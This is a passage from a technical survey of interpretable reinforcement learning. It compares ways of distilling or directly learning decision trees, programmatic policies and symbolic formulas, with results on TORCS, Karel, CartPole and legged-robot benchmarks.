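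Topin and colleagues tested the method on a road with three lanes. One lane is slow but safe, and the other two have potholes. A deep tree can switch lanes to avoid the potholes, but a shallow one cannot encode all their positions, so its best policy is to stay in the slow lane. When depth was limited, their method found this policy, while VIPER kept imitating the expert's lane changes and scored lower. On CartPole, all three versions of their method averaged at least 198.7 out of 200 with trees of depth two.

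### Why learning to ask questions is hard

Kohler and colleagues explain that this approach is difficult because the agent sees only part of the state. Before its first question, the agent sees the same bounds in every cell, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. Agents usually handle such problems by remembering earlier observations, but a tree cannot do this because it always starts again at the root. The agent therefore needs a deterministic "memoryless" policy, which depends only on the present observation.

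Finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, even with a known model, so no known efficient method always succeeds. This worst-case result does not show that learning will fail on a typical task. Finding an optimal decision tree for ordinary classification is also NP-hard, yet CART often does well.

A more specific difficulty is that the best memoryless policy may not be best from every state. Kohler and colleagues apply the discount factor of 0.99 to questions as well as moves. With ζ = 0.5, the one-test tree has an average value of 73.9, compared with 50 for asking questions forever and 49.75 for always going down. But from the top right cell, always going down is worth 99 and the tree only 73.9. Q-learning normally relies on one policy being best from every state. Here, the value of an observation also depends on which cells the agent tends to be in when it sees it, which changes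 with the policy.

The main experiment fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried many combinations of learning settings, running each one ten times for a million steps. Q-learning found the optimal one-test tree in 3 per cent of runs. When the policy could see the cell, Q-learning found an optimal policy in 50 per cent of runs, with or without questions available, so adding questions did not cause the failures. In a separate experiment with 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, the most common result was a tree with no tests, which repeats one action forever.

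Those percentages average over good and bad settings. "Asymmetric" methods succeeded more often. Like Topin and colleagues' method, they use a second Q-function that sees the true cell during training. With its best settings, asymmetric Q-learning found the right tree in all ten runs. The 3 per cent figure therefore shows how sensitive ordinary Q-learning is to its settings, not that the tree is nearly impossible to learn.

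As a control, Kohler and colleagues used a classification task with four data points. The next point is random whatever the agent does, so the bounds contain everything the agent needs to predict its rewards, and the problem is no longer partially observable. Reinforcement learning consistently found the optimal tree. This task is also easier because the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. But Q-learning succeeded much more often when it could see the cell, even though it still had to plan ahead, which also suggests that partial observability is what makes the original problem hard.

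Kohler and colleagues also repeated the CartPole experiment and could not reproduce the earlier success. With the best settings, the PPO version averaged 139 and the deep Q-network version averaged 53. Some individual trees scored 160 to 175, but the most common ones scored about 10 because they always pushed the cart the same way or repeated a question forever. Imitation reliably produced good trees. The comparison is not exact, because the original paper left out some details, including how it limited depth. Kohler and colleagues also did not test the original paper's most successful version, which used a nearest-neighbour model.

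The paper recommends that researchers focus on imitation or on trees trained with a structure fixed in advance. It puts DTPO in the second group, although DTPO fixes only the tree's maximum size. The evidence supports the recommendation as it applies to trees learned one question at a time. It is weaker for direct training in general, because the main benchmark has only four cells and the experiments did not include OMDT or DTPO.

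### Which route to take

If a good network already exists, it usually makes sense to distil it first, even if the tree will replace it, and then compare the tree's return with the network's. If the returns are close, as they were for most of the large trees in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, and the network is near-optimal, training a tree directly can gain little unless the tree must also be smaller.

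A large gap does not necessarily mean that imitation is the wrong approach. The teacher may be weak, it may choose between equally good actions in a way that is hard for a tree to copy, or CART may have missed a good tree. Checking for these problems takes less work than switching to a new training method. OMDT and DTPO are not ready alternatives for simulated robots such as Walker2D, where distilled trees fell far short of their teachers. These robots need continuous actions, and the published tests of both methods use small sets of discrete actions.

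Direct optimisation is most attractive when the tree must be very small and the task has either a known model with at most a few thousand states or a deterministic simulator with few features. It is also the better choice when proof is needed that no better tree of that size exists. dtPAYNT extends direct optimisation to hundreds of thousands of states if a good small tree exists. For larger or random environments without a known model, DTPO is worth trying when no good teacher is available or when a distilled tree of the required size performs badly.

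## Searching for a program that imitates the network

A program can do things that a decision tree cannot, such as repeating an action until something changes or adding up recent sensor readings. This freedom makes programs harder to optimise. For example, a robot at one end of a corridor with ten free cells ahead of it walks to the far end under the program "while the way ahead is clear, move". If "while" is changed to "if", it takes one step and stops. There is no program halfway between the two, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow, and one program's return is a poor guide to the returns of similar programs.

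Trial and error is also slow, because measuring a candidate's return requires running it in the environment. Given a record of the teacher network's actions in many states, a search can score thousands of candidates against that record and run only the promising ones.

### Policy languages and sketches

Verma and colleagues called their 2018 version of this approach programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning. It uses a small language for writing policies, with constants, basic arithmetic and two operations on past sensor readings. "Peek" looks up a single reading, and "fold" combines several, for example by adding them. Even this language allows far too many programs to search, so the user supplies a sketch, a grammar that fixes the shape of the programs and leaves conditions and constants open.

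Their sketch for the racing simulator TORCS assumes that a good driver switches between PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, like the acceleration formula shown earlier. In simplified notation, with P, I and D for a controller's three terms, the sketch is:

```
P = target − latest reading
I = sum of (target − reading) over the last five readings
D = previous reading − latest reading

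controller = c1 × P + c2 × I + c3 × D
condition  = weighted sum of latest sensor readings > 0,
             or several such tests joined by "and" or "or"
program    = controller,
             or: if condition then program else program
```

The search has to find the number of branches, the conditions, the sensor that each controller watches and the coefficients.

### Neurally directed program search

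The search algorithm, neurally directed program search (NDPS), works as follows.

1. Let the network drive a lap, and record its sensor readings and actions.
2. List templates that the sketch allows, which are programs with blanks for the constants. Fill in the constants so that each program imitates the network, run the closest imitators in the simulator, and start from the one with the highest reward.
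3. Let the current program drive a lap. Label its readings with the actions the network would have taken, and add them to the record, as in DAgger.
4. Make new templates by deleting parts of the current program and regrowing them from the sketch's rules, shorter ones first.
5. Tune the constants in each template, and keep the program whose actions are closest to the network's over the whole record.
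6. Repeat from step 3 until the reward stops improving.

Bayesian optimisation tunes the constants without needing a gradient. It builds a statistical model of how the error depends on the constants and uses it to choose the next values to try. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) also separates the two jobs, with an outer search over the program's structure and an inner one over its parameters.

Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and ran each version for twelve hours. The table shows lap times in seconds on an easy track (CG-Speedway-1) and a harder one (Aalborg). A dash means the search found no program that could finish.

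| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 54.3 | 109.7 |
| NDPS program | 61.6 | 158.9 |
| NDPS without if-then-else | 61.6 | 165.1 |
| NDPS without a teacher | 127.1 | – |
| NDPS without added histories | – | – |
| NDPS without the sketch | – | – |

The program is 13 per cent slower than the network on the easy track and 45 per cent slower on Aalborg, so it falls well short of matching the network's return. The added histories matter, as they did on the kart track, because the network's own laps do not show how to recover from the program's mistakes. The failure without the sketch means much of the program's success depends on a person having guessed that PID controllers would work.

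### Reading the driver's program

The acceleration formula shown earlier belongs to the program for Aalborg. Here is that program in full, rearranged slightly, with r and r′ again standing for the latest engine-speed reading and the one before it:

```
1  if −0.001 < track position < 0.001:
2      target = 0.44
3  else:
4      target = 0.40
5  acceleration = 3.97 × (target − r)
6               + 0.01 × (sum of target − r over five readings)
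7               + 48.79 × (r′ − r)
```

Track position runs from about −1 to 1, so the band that line 1 sets around the centre of the track is extremely narrow, and the car probably spends little time in it. Outside the band, the lower target on line 4 reduces acceleration by about 0.16. Line 6 has little effect. If engine speed has been 0.1 below its target for five readings, line 6 adds 0.005 to acceleration, while line 5 adds 0.40. On line 7, a rise of only 0.01 in engine speed between readings cuts acceleration by 0.49, which stops the car from speeding up abruptly.

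The steering program is a single PID controller that brings the car back towards the centre line and resists sideways movement. Together, the two programs use only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and track position. Neither receives information about the road ahead, so the car cannot slow down before a bend and has to travel at a speed that suits the whole track. The program from the easier CG-Speedway-1 track has the same structure but higher target engine speeds, 0.64 and 0.60.

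NDPS uses imitation to guide the search but uses the reward to decide when to stop. The resulting program explains its own driving clearly but the network's poorly. Its steering varied less than the network's, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1 and 0.25 on Aalborg, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. The program also doesn't show how the network used the other 27 sensors.

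Besides being readable, the program copes better than the network with missing sensor readings and unfamiliar tracks. Verma and colleagues randomly blocked the two sensors the program depends on, engine speed and track position. When each reading had a 50 per cent chance of being blocked, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, and the network drove 21. On Aalborg, the program drove 1,477 metres and the network 71. At 90 per cent, the program drove only 200 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and 287 on Aalborg, but the network drove no more than 20 on either. The programs also completed laps on all four unseen tracks in the test, two for each training track, while the networks crashed on all of them.

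NDPS was less impressive on classic control tasks. Its best program for CartPole averaged 183 points out of 200, compared with 198 for the network, and its best mountain-car program took about 108 steps to escape the valley, compared with 85 for the network. Bayesian optimisation did worse on these tasks than a logical constraint solver because it often got stuck in local optima when there were only two or three possible actions.

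### Keeping the teacher close to the program

An NDPS teacher never changes, even if the sketch cannot express what it does. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL, which improves the teacher and the program in turn:

1. Start with a program π, such as a simple hand-written controller.
2. Add a small neural correction f, so that the combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s). Train f by reinforcement learning, leaving π unchanged.
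3. Fit a new program to imitate h, using DAgger.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new program.

Because λ is small, the teacher stays close to a policy the program can represent. Step 3 is called projection because it resembles finding the closest point in a restricted set.

The next table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 training runs and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash. An entry of "Crash" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

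| Track | Hand-written start | Neural network | NDPS | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine 2 | 403 (0%) | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

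NDPS had exactly the same crash rates as the network, which suggests that when the network failed, the program trained to imitate it failed too. PROPEL was faster and much more reliable, but some of that reliability came from its starting point, a slow controller that never crashes. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, its programs failed on several tracks. The trees were faster than the programs on every track but crashed more often on the three harder ones.

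### Small edits

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) edits the program piece by piece, without a sketch. Each round tries replacing every part of the current program with every short expression that fits there, and keeps the edit that makes the program best match the teacher. A type system rules out invalid expressions, such as adding a number to a yes-or-no test. The new expression may contain the old one, so programs can grow well beyond the length of a single edit. Between rounds, the method adds data as DAgger does.

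The teacher was a small network that swings a pendulum upright. After four rounds, the method found this program, where θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity:

torque = sin θ × cos(exp(sign(ω − 1 + exp(cos θ)²)))

It is short but not easy to read. However, "sign" returns only 1 or −1 (leaving aside zero), so the outer functions can take only two values, and the formula simplifies to:

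```
if ω > 1 − exp(2 cos θ):
    torque = −0.91 × sin θ
else:
    torque = 0.93 × sin θ
```

Near the top, the threshold is about −6.4, so the condition holds unless the pendulum is falling quickly in one direction, and the torque pushes against the lean. By round 56, the program had 121 tokens (function calls and their arguments). It imitated the network more closely than the early program did, but it earned only slightly more reward and may be too long to explain much, so the early program is the better replacement for the network.

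### Searching a learned space of programs

Another way to deal with abrupt changes is to rearrange the space so that similar programs are close together. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called LEAPS. LEAPS uses no teacher, so its output is a programmatic policy and not a surrogate. The programs control Karel, a robot on a grid that can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers. They can contain loops, but they can test only whether nearby cells are clear and whether there is a marker in Karel's cell.

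Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs and used 35,000 of them to train an encoder network, which turns a program into a list of numbers (its code), and a decoder, which turns the code back into a program. The networks are trained to reconstruct programs accurately and to give similar codes to programs that behave similarly, such as "repeat move twice" and "move, move". To solve a task, LEAPS samples many codes, decodes and runs them, and shifts its next samples towards the codes whose programs earned the most reward. The encoder and decoder can be reused for other tasks. A successor, *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (2023), combines several decoded programs into a longer one.

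Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, tested whether the learned space was worth having. Their alternative was simple hill climbing on the programs themselves. It deletes a random part of the current program, regrows it at random from the grammar, and moves to a variant that earns more. If 250 variants bring no improvement, it starts again from a new random program. These are the average returns on four hard tasks, where 1 is a perfect score:

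| Task | LEAPS | Composed programs | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, then reach a goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Visit cells without crossing the path | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Put a marker in every cell | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

On six easier tasks, hill climbing and the composed programs both scored 1.00. Carvalho and colleagues then ran hill climbing in both spaces from 10,000 starting points. Small changes preserved behaviour about equally well in the two spaces. The learned space places similar programs together, but searches there were more likely to get stuck at a poor program.

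*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) tested program search on 14 continuous games and found that systematic enumeration on a laptop beat a coding agent. The best results came from having the agent propose a program's overall structure, or sketch, and enumeration fill the gaps. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) uses a language model to guide the search for Karel programs. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to write programs. The resulting programs were competitive with an established method on grid tasks, and the approach needed far fewer samples.

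### Using gradients to choose the structure

Gradients can still help if a neural network stands in for the unfinished parts of a program. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) presents NEAR, a method that fills each gap with a network and trains the result. Since the network can represent almost anything that might go in the gap, the error that remains after training is an optimistic estimate of the finished program's error. The search can therefore put off partial programs that do badly even with networks filling their gaps. Shah and colleagues tested NEAR on classification, not control. One program recognised mice sniffing each other with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network.

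If the language contains only if-then-else and weighted sums, a search may be unnecessary. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, translate a network directly into a program. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Once it is clear which units are on, the whole network is one linear formula. In their example, a network has two inputs and three hidden units. When only the third unit is on, with value x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2, the output is

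1.2 × (x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2) + 1.4 = 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84

The program tests whether each unit is on and then applies the matching formula. It gives the same output as the network for every input, which is not guaranteed for a program fitted to samples. However, larger networks produce larger programs. Three hidden units give up to eight formulas, and the CartPole network with two layers of 64 units would need 128 tests before each action. Orfanos and Lelis therefore keep the acting network very small and allow only the critic to be large. Their programs matched or outperformed those of earlier methods, but the translation does not make an existing large network readable.

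π-PRL, which Qiu and Zhu published in 2022, also needs no teacher. It trains a mixture of program structures by gradient descent, much as a soft tree mixes leaves, and then extracts the most probable structure. *DiPRL* (2026) shows that this last step can be as damaging as hardening a soft tree. Its programs are chains of the form "if condition then action, else …", and the mixture gives a probability p_d to a chain that ends at depth d. DiPRL adds a penalty during training on the entropy

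H = −Σ p_d log p_d

which is zero when all the probability is on one structure. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three depths, H is 1.03, and extraction discards half the mixture. With 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, H is 0.15 and extraction discards 3 per cent. The penalty strengthens automatically as training goes on, because a strong penalty at the start can lock in a poor structure.

| Task | π-PRL mixture | π-PRL extracted | π-PRL after more training | DiPRL | Neural network |
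|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Half-cheetah with hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 | −780 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 | −657 |

These are averages over three runs, and π-PRL's results varied widely between runs. On the mountain car, VIPER's trees still did better than DiPRL, averaging −97 compared with −111. DiPRL's CartPole program has a single test on a weighted sum of all four features and scores the full 500 points. The language has no loops. The entropy penalty covers only the choice of structure, so the smooth tests still have to become yes-or-no tests at the end.

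### Whether programs generalise better than networks

PROPEL's results give mixed support to the common view, based on transfer results in TORCS and Karel, that programs cope better than networks with conditions unlike those in training. Its programs usually finished in 10 of 20 combinations of training track and unseen test track, compared with 2 for the network. But all six transfers from the two easy tracks to the three harder ones failed because, like networks, programs that have learned to drive fast on gentle bends crash on sharp ones.

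Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, reran several of the original comparisons. The group, which includes Lelis, develops programmatic policies itself. It suspected that the TORCS programs transferred because they were slow. The reward in those experiments was

β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. When the car points straight along the track, this is V × (β − |d|), so going faster pays only if the car is closer to the centre than β. The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues retrained the network with β = 0.5 and left its 29 sensors alone.

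The cautious networks took 77 seconds per lap on the first training track, up from 54. Of the 13 that learned to complete that track, 76 per cent finished on one unseen track and 69 per cent on the other. All four that learned Aalborg finished on both of its test tracks, and they were faster than the NDPS program on Aalborg and both test tracks. In TORCS, changing the training reward removed most of the programs' advantage, without using a sketch or reducing the inputs. But training was unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned the first track and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, and the transfer figures exclude the rest.

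In Karel, much of the difference in transfer came from the inputs. LEAPS programs sense only the cells next to the robot, while the network that had failed to transfer received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local inputs as the programs, plus its own last action. The table shows the return on the small training grids, then on grids of 100 by 100 cells.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Small network, local view |
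|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

With a local view, an agent can learn a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. In the original experiments, a more complex network with memory had the same view but mostly failed, so using a simpler network and giving it a record of its last action also mattered.

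Results on a parking task partly favoured programs. The agent had to leave a parking space, and the test spaces were tighter than those in training. The average success rate of programs written as state machines, which switch between a few fixed manoeuvres, fell from 26 per cent in training to 16 per cent in testing. The networks' average fell further, from 86 per cent to 18 per cent. Two of the 30 programs solved every test case, but none of the 15 networks did.

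Nobody has measured the sketch's effect separately. It restricts the TORCS programs to simple controllers with few inputs, which may help them transfer but also makes them slow. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would stop transferring if a search could optimise them better for the training track. PROPEL's results hint at this, since its Aalborg programs were faster than the 2018 program but usually crashed on Alpine 2, which the 2018 program had finished. A proper test would compare programs and networks at the same speed and with the same inputs.

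Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalise better on tasks that need an algorithm with structured memory. For example, they built a maze with few walls to follow. After 21 rounds of writing and revising programs, a language model produced breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, which solved mazes of any size. A network with memory scored about 0.1. But the program reads the positions of the goal and every wall before it moves, while the task is meant for an agent that senses only the cells around it. The comparison therefore seems to repeat the mismatch in inputs that exaggerated the programs' advantage in Karel.

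## Fitting a formula to a continuous controller

The racing programs used PID formulas because their sketch allowed no others. Symbolic regression instead treats both the formula's structure and its constants as unknown, as *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) explains.

### Searching for a formula

Most searches store a candidate formula as an expression tree, which is not a decision tree. Its inner nodes are operators, and its leaves are inputs or constants. Suppose a motor balances a pendulum, where θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity. The formula torque = −2θ − 0.5ω becomes:

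```
          +
       /     \
      ×       ×
     / \     / \
   −2   θ −0.5  ω
```

The score usually combines fit and length:

score = average squared error + λ × number of nodes

Each new term adds four nodes to this formula (a plus, a times, a constant and an input). If λ is 0.001, the term has to cut the squared error by more than 0.004 to be worth keeping. Some searches also assign higher complexity to operators that are harder to read. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) assigns 1 to an input, a constant, a sum or a product, 2 to a division, 4 to a hyperbolic tangent and 5 to an "if". The pendulum formula has complexity 7, and wrapping it in a hyperbolic tangent to limit the torque raises that to 11.

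The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, so many searches use genetic programming. The search keeps a population of formulas, selects good ones, swaps subexpressions between pairs, changes some constants at random, and repeats this for many generations. It can return the best formula at each level of complexity, so a person can choose how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula.

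Formulas suit controllers whose action is a number, because such actions often change gradually with the state. A tree with constant leaves can only approximate a gradual change in steps, so it needs at least 20 leaves to stay within 0.05 of a torque that ranges from −1 to 1.

Some methods are quicker if the user can guess which terms the formula needs. In sparse dictionary learning, the user lists candidate terms, such as θ, ω, θ² and sin θ, and the method finds a weighted sum that uses only a few of them. It cannot find a term missing from the list. *SINDy-RL* (2024) used this method to distill neural policies into surrogates with comparable performance and smoother control.

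### When a close fit controls badly

A formula can match the teacher's recorded actions closely and still fail when it takes control. Suppose a drone has to hover over a point. Let x be its distance from the point in metres and d the distance the wind pushes it in one step. The teacher moves the drone by

u = −d − 0.01x

which cancels the wind and slowly brings the drone back. If d varies evenly between −1 and 1, the wind accounts for nearly all the variation in the teacher's actions. A search that penalises length might drop the small term and leave a slight constant error:

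u = −d + 0.02

Near the target, the average squared error is about 0.0004, and the formula explains 99.9 per cent of the variance in the teacher's actions. But the drone now moves 2 centimetres in the same direction at every step, so after 1,000 steps it is 20 metres away. If the formula had kept the term −0.01x and made the same constant error, the regression error near the target would have been almost the same, but the drone would have settled 2 metres from the target.

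DAgger would help here, because once the drone had drifted away, the teacher's labels would reveal the missing term. Without such interaction, continuous actions can be much harder to imitate than discrete ones. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) presents control problems in which disturbances die out quickly and the teacher is smooth and deterministic. On these problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on the teacher's records can make errors in operation that grow exponentially with the number of steps, relative to the error achievable on those records. This happens because the records are consistent with two different systems, and imitating the teacher well enough destabilises one of them. Most fitted formulas are smooth and deterministic, so the result applies to them. It is a worst-case result, however,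 and Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning works if the teacher's records are spread over enough states.

### Scoring formulas by return

Hein and colleagues avoided the mismatch between fit and performance by evolving formulas to maximize return. Their method is meant for industrial systems such as gas turbines, where testing a bad policy would be too costly.

1. Train neural networks on operating records to predict the next state and the reward. Together they form a "world model".
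2. Run each candidate formula in the world model from a fixed set of starting states, and add up the rewards.
3. Breed new formulas from the best ones, and repeat.

For comparison, they trained a neural policy in the same world model and evolved other formulas to imitate its actions. The table gives penalties (lower is better) in the world model for the network and for the formulas evolved to maximize return.

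| Task | Network's penalty | Network's complexity | Formulas' median penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 41.0 | 1,581 | 41.8 from complexity 5 |
| Cart-pole | 27.1 | 2,471 | 27.5 or less from complexity 13 |
| Industrial benchmark | 165.5 | 43,617 | higher than the network's |

Hein and colleagues then tested every policy on the true dynamics. On the mountain car, imitation worked almost as well as evolving for return. Even the one-symbol formula "force = velocity" got the car up the hill. On cart-pole, the formulas evolved for return did better than the imitations at almost every complexity. From complexity 11 upward, the median formula also outperformed the network, which had apparently learned to exploit errors in the world model.

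The industrial benchmark has three continuous actions, delayed effects and hidden variables, so its policies can use the last 30 readings of six quantities. Imitation failed completely there, while formulas evolved to maximize return outperformed the network from complexity 11 upwards. The imitation runs used populations ten times as large, so a weaker search does not explain the failure. However, they learned only from the teacher's own trajectories, without DAgger, so the experiment is stronger evidence against plain cloning than against distillation in general.

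*Kozax* (2025) also argues for direct optimisation, because a distilled formula depends on the quality of its teacher and may lose information. Its method evolved formulas that consistently swing up an acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each candidate has to run in a simulator or model, but faster software reduces the time this takes. *Enabling Population-Level Parallelism in Tree-Based Genetic Programming for GPU Acceleration* (2025) reports speeds up to 304 times those of earlier programs for graphics processors. None of these formulas can explain a network's behaviour, however, because they are not made to imitate a network.

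### Deep symbolic policy and anchoring

A neural network can also learn to write the formulas. Landajuela and colleagues (2021) do this in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, using a method they call deep symbolic policy. It builds on *Deep Symbolic Regression* (Petersen, Larma and colleagues, 2021), which used a similar approach to fit formulas to data.

A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its earlier outputs, writes the formula one symbol at a time. It would write the pendulum formula as "+, ×, −2, θ, ×, −0.5, ω", putting each operator before its arguments so that the formula needs no brackets. The method then runs the finished formula in the environment and uses its return to train the network.

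An ordinary policy gradient would raise the average return of everything the network writes. Only the best formula matters, so deep symbolic policy uses a "risk-seeking" gradient, which raises the average of the top few per cent:

objective = average of R over formulas with R ≥ R_ε

Here R is a formula's return and R_ε is the return needed to rank in the top share ε. If the network generates 1,000 formulas and ε is 5 per cent, only the best 50 affect the update. If the threshold is 400, a formula with a return of 900 gets a weight of 500, and one with a return of 399 gets none. The network may settle too early on a few ways of starting a formula, so the method also adjusts the network's initial probabilities and rewards variety.

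Robots with several motors need several formulas at once. With a million candidates for each of four motors, there are 10²⁴ combinations. Anchoring avoids searching them jointly by starting from a trained neural controller:

1. Search for a formula for the first action while the neural controller supplies the others. Score each candidate by the return of the combined policy.
2. Keep the best formula, and search for one for the second action while the controller supplies the rest.
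3. Continue until formulas have replaced all the controller's outputs.

The example therefore requires four searches of a million candidates each. The order may matter, because the first formula has to work well with the neural controller, which is later removed, while later formulas can compensate for earlier ones.

Across eight benchmark environments, the formulas had a better average rank and a higher average normalised reward than seven leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms. They did not necessarily win on every task, since a method that always comes second can have the best average rank. Landajuela and colleagues describe anchoring as distillation, but it scores formulas by return, so a formula may replace the network successfully while acting quite differently from it.

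*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about controlling mobile networks, also fits each action dimension separately, but it fits them all in parallel to the teacher's outputs. A separate module then corrects combinations of actions that break joint constraints. This method stays closer to the teacher, but its fitting step cannot detect when small errors in different actions combine to cause harm.

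### Training the network and the formula together

*S-REINFORCE* (Dutta, Wang and colleagues, 2023) alternates between a network and a formula during training. The network learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. From episode 400, genetic programming fits formulas to the network's action probabilities every tenth episode. For much of the training, the formulas also choose the actions in every tenth episode. In those episodes, the update weights the results by the ratio of the network's probability for each action to the formula's, which corrects for the formula having chosen the actions.

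| Task | S-REINFORCE | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 198 ± 2 | 189 ± 8 |
| Acrobot | −110 ± 46 | −162 ± 102 |
| Lunar lander | −275 ± 83 | −295 ± 66 |

These are average returns over five runs of 2,000 episodes. The network chooses most of the actions during training, so the gains do not show how well the formulas would do alone. Neither method solved the lunar lander task, which REINFORCE needs about 20,000 episodes to solve.

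The CartPole formula is short:

probability of pushing left = 0.52 − 2θ − 0.595ω

The formula does not use the cart's state and pushes in the direction the pole is leaning or swinging. But with a lean of 0.1 and an angular velocity of 1, it gives a probability of −0.275. Dutta and colleagues replace negative probabilities with 0.5, so anyone who read only the formula would misjudge the policy in those states.

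Reading the lunar-lander formulas exposes a worse fault. The average command to the side engine is

0.95 × angle × angular velocity × leg contact / height

Leg contact is 0 until a particular leg touches the ground, so the average command is zero for the whole descent. The formula for the command's spread gives only 0.01 in flight, and the side engine fires only when the command is beyond ±0.5, so it almost never fires during the descent, when it is needed. After touchdown the height is close to zero, and dividing by it can produce an enormous command.

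### Robots with many joints

Symbolic regression has had much less success with legged robots. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) distilled four gaits of a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with hip, thigh and calf joints. Each teacher had trained for 205 simulated hours. Acero and Li used a version of DAgger in which the teacher and surrogate take turns acting within an episode, with the teacher acting less and less often. Ten simulated minutes of data per gait were enough for two of the three types of surrogate.

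The table shows the share of variance in the teacher's actions that each type explained on held-out data. Boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees. An explainable boosting machine adds up a learned curve for each input and a learned surface for some pairs of inputs.

| Gait | Boosted trees | Explainable boosting machine | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Trot | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
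| Pace | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Bound | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

Both kinds of boosted model ran stably on their own and often earned slightly more reward than the teacher. The formulas could not keep the robot moving for more than a couple of gait cycles, even with up to 90 terms each. But when the teacher took every second step, the formulas generally matched the alternatives, and outperformed them by 12 per cent on pacing and 10 per cent on bounding. The teacher's frequent corrections evidently hid the formulas' errors. Acero and Li suggest that a longer search might find better formulas, but the searches were already slow.

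The two successful surrogates imitated the teacher about equally well but ranked the importance of its inputs differently. Close imitation therefore did not establish which inputs the network relied on.

More recent controllers for complex robots are mostly short programs, optimised for return rather than to imitate a network. *Code to Control* (2026) reports a half-cheetah controller that ran 212.55 metres in 1,000 steps, at an average of 4.25 metres per second. This is notable because small trees have often failed on the half-cheetah. Its swimmer travelled 12.83 metres. The humanoid did not walk, and its median displacement was 0.44 metres backwards. Its seemingly respectable return of 472.92 was due entirely to the reward for staying alive, which came to 512.

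*Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) describes evolved controllers for the same family of simulated robots. In its method, MATPG, small programs compete to choose a route through a graph, and the programs at the end of the route output a number for each motor. A simpler method, MAPLE, matched MATPG on standard single tasks with a smaller model. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) uses a language model to write programs and a gradient-free search to set their parameters. All the policies it reports for its control tasks are under 35 lines long.

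### What engineers can do with a formula

A formula made of smooth functions gives a smooth output, while a tree with constant leaves makes the motor jump whenever the state crosses a threshold. Smoothness also allows an engineer to check stability near a target. For a pendulum close to upright, in suitable units, gravity adds θ to the angular acceleration. With the formula from the start of this section,

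angular acceleration = θ + torque = −θ − 0.5ω

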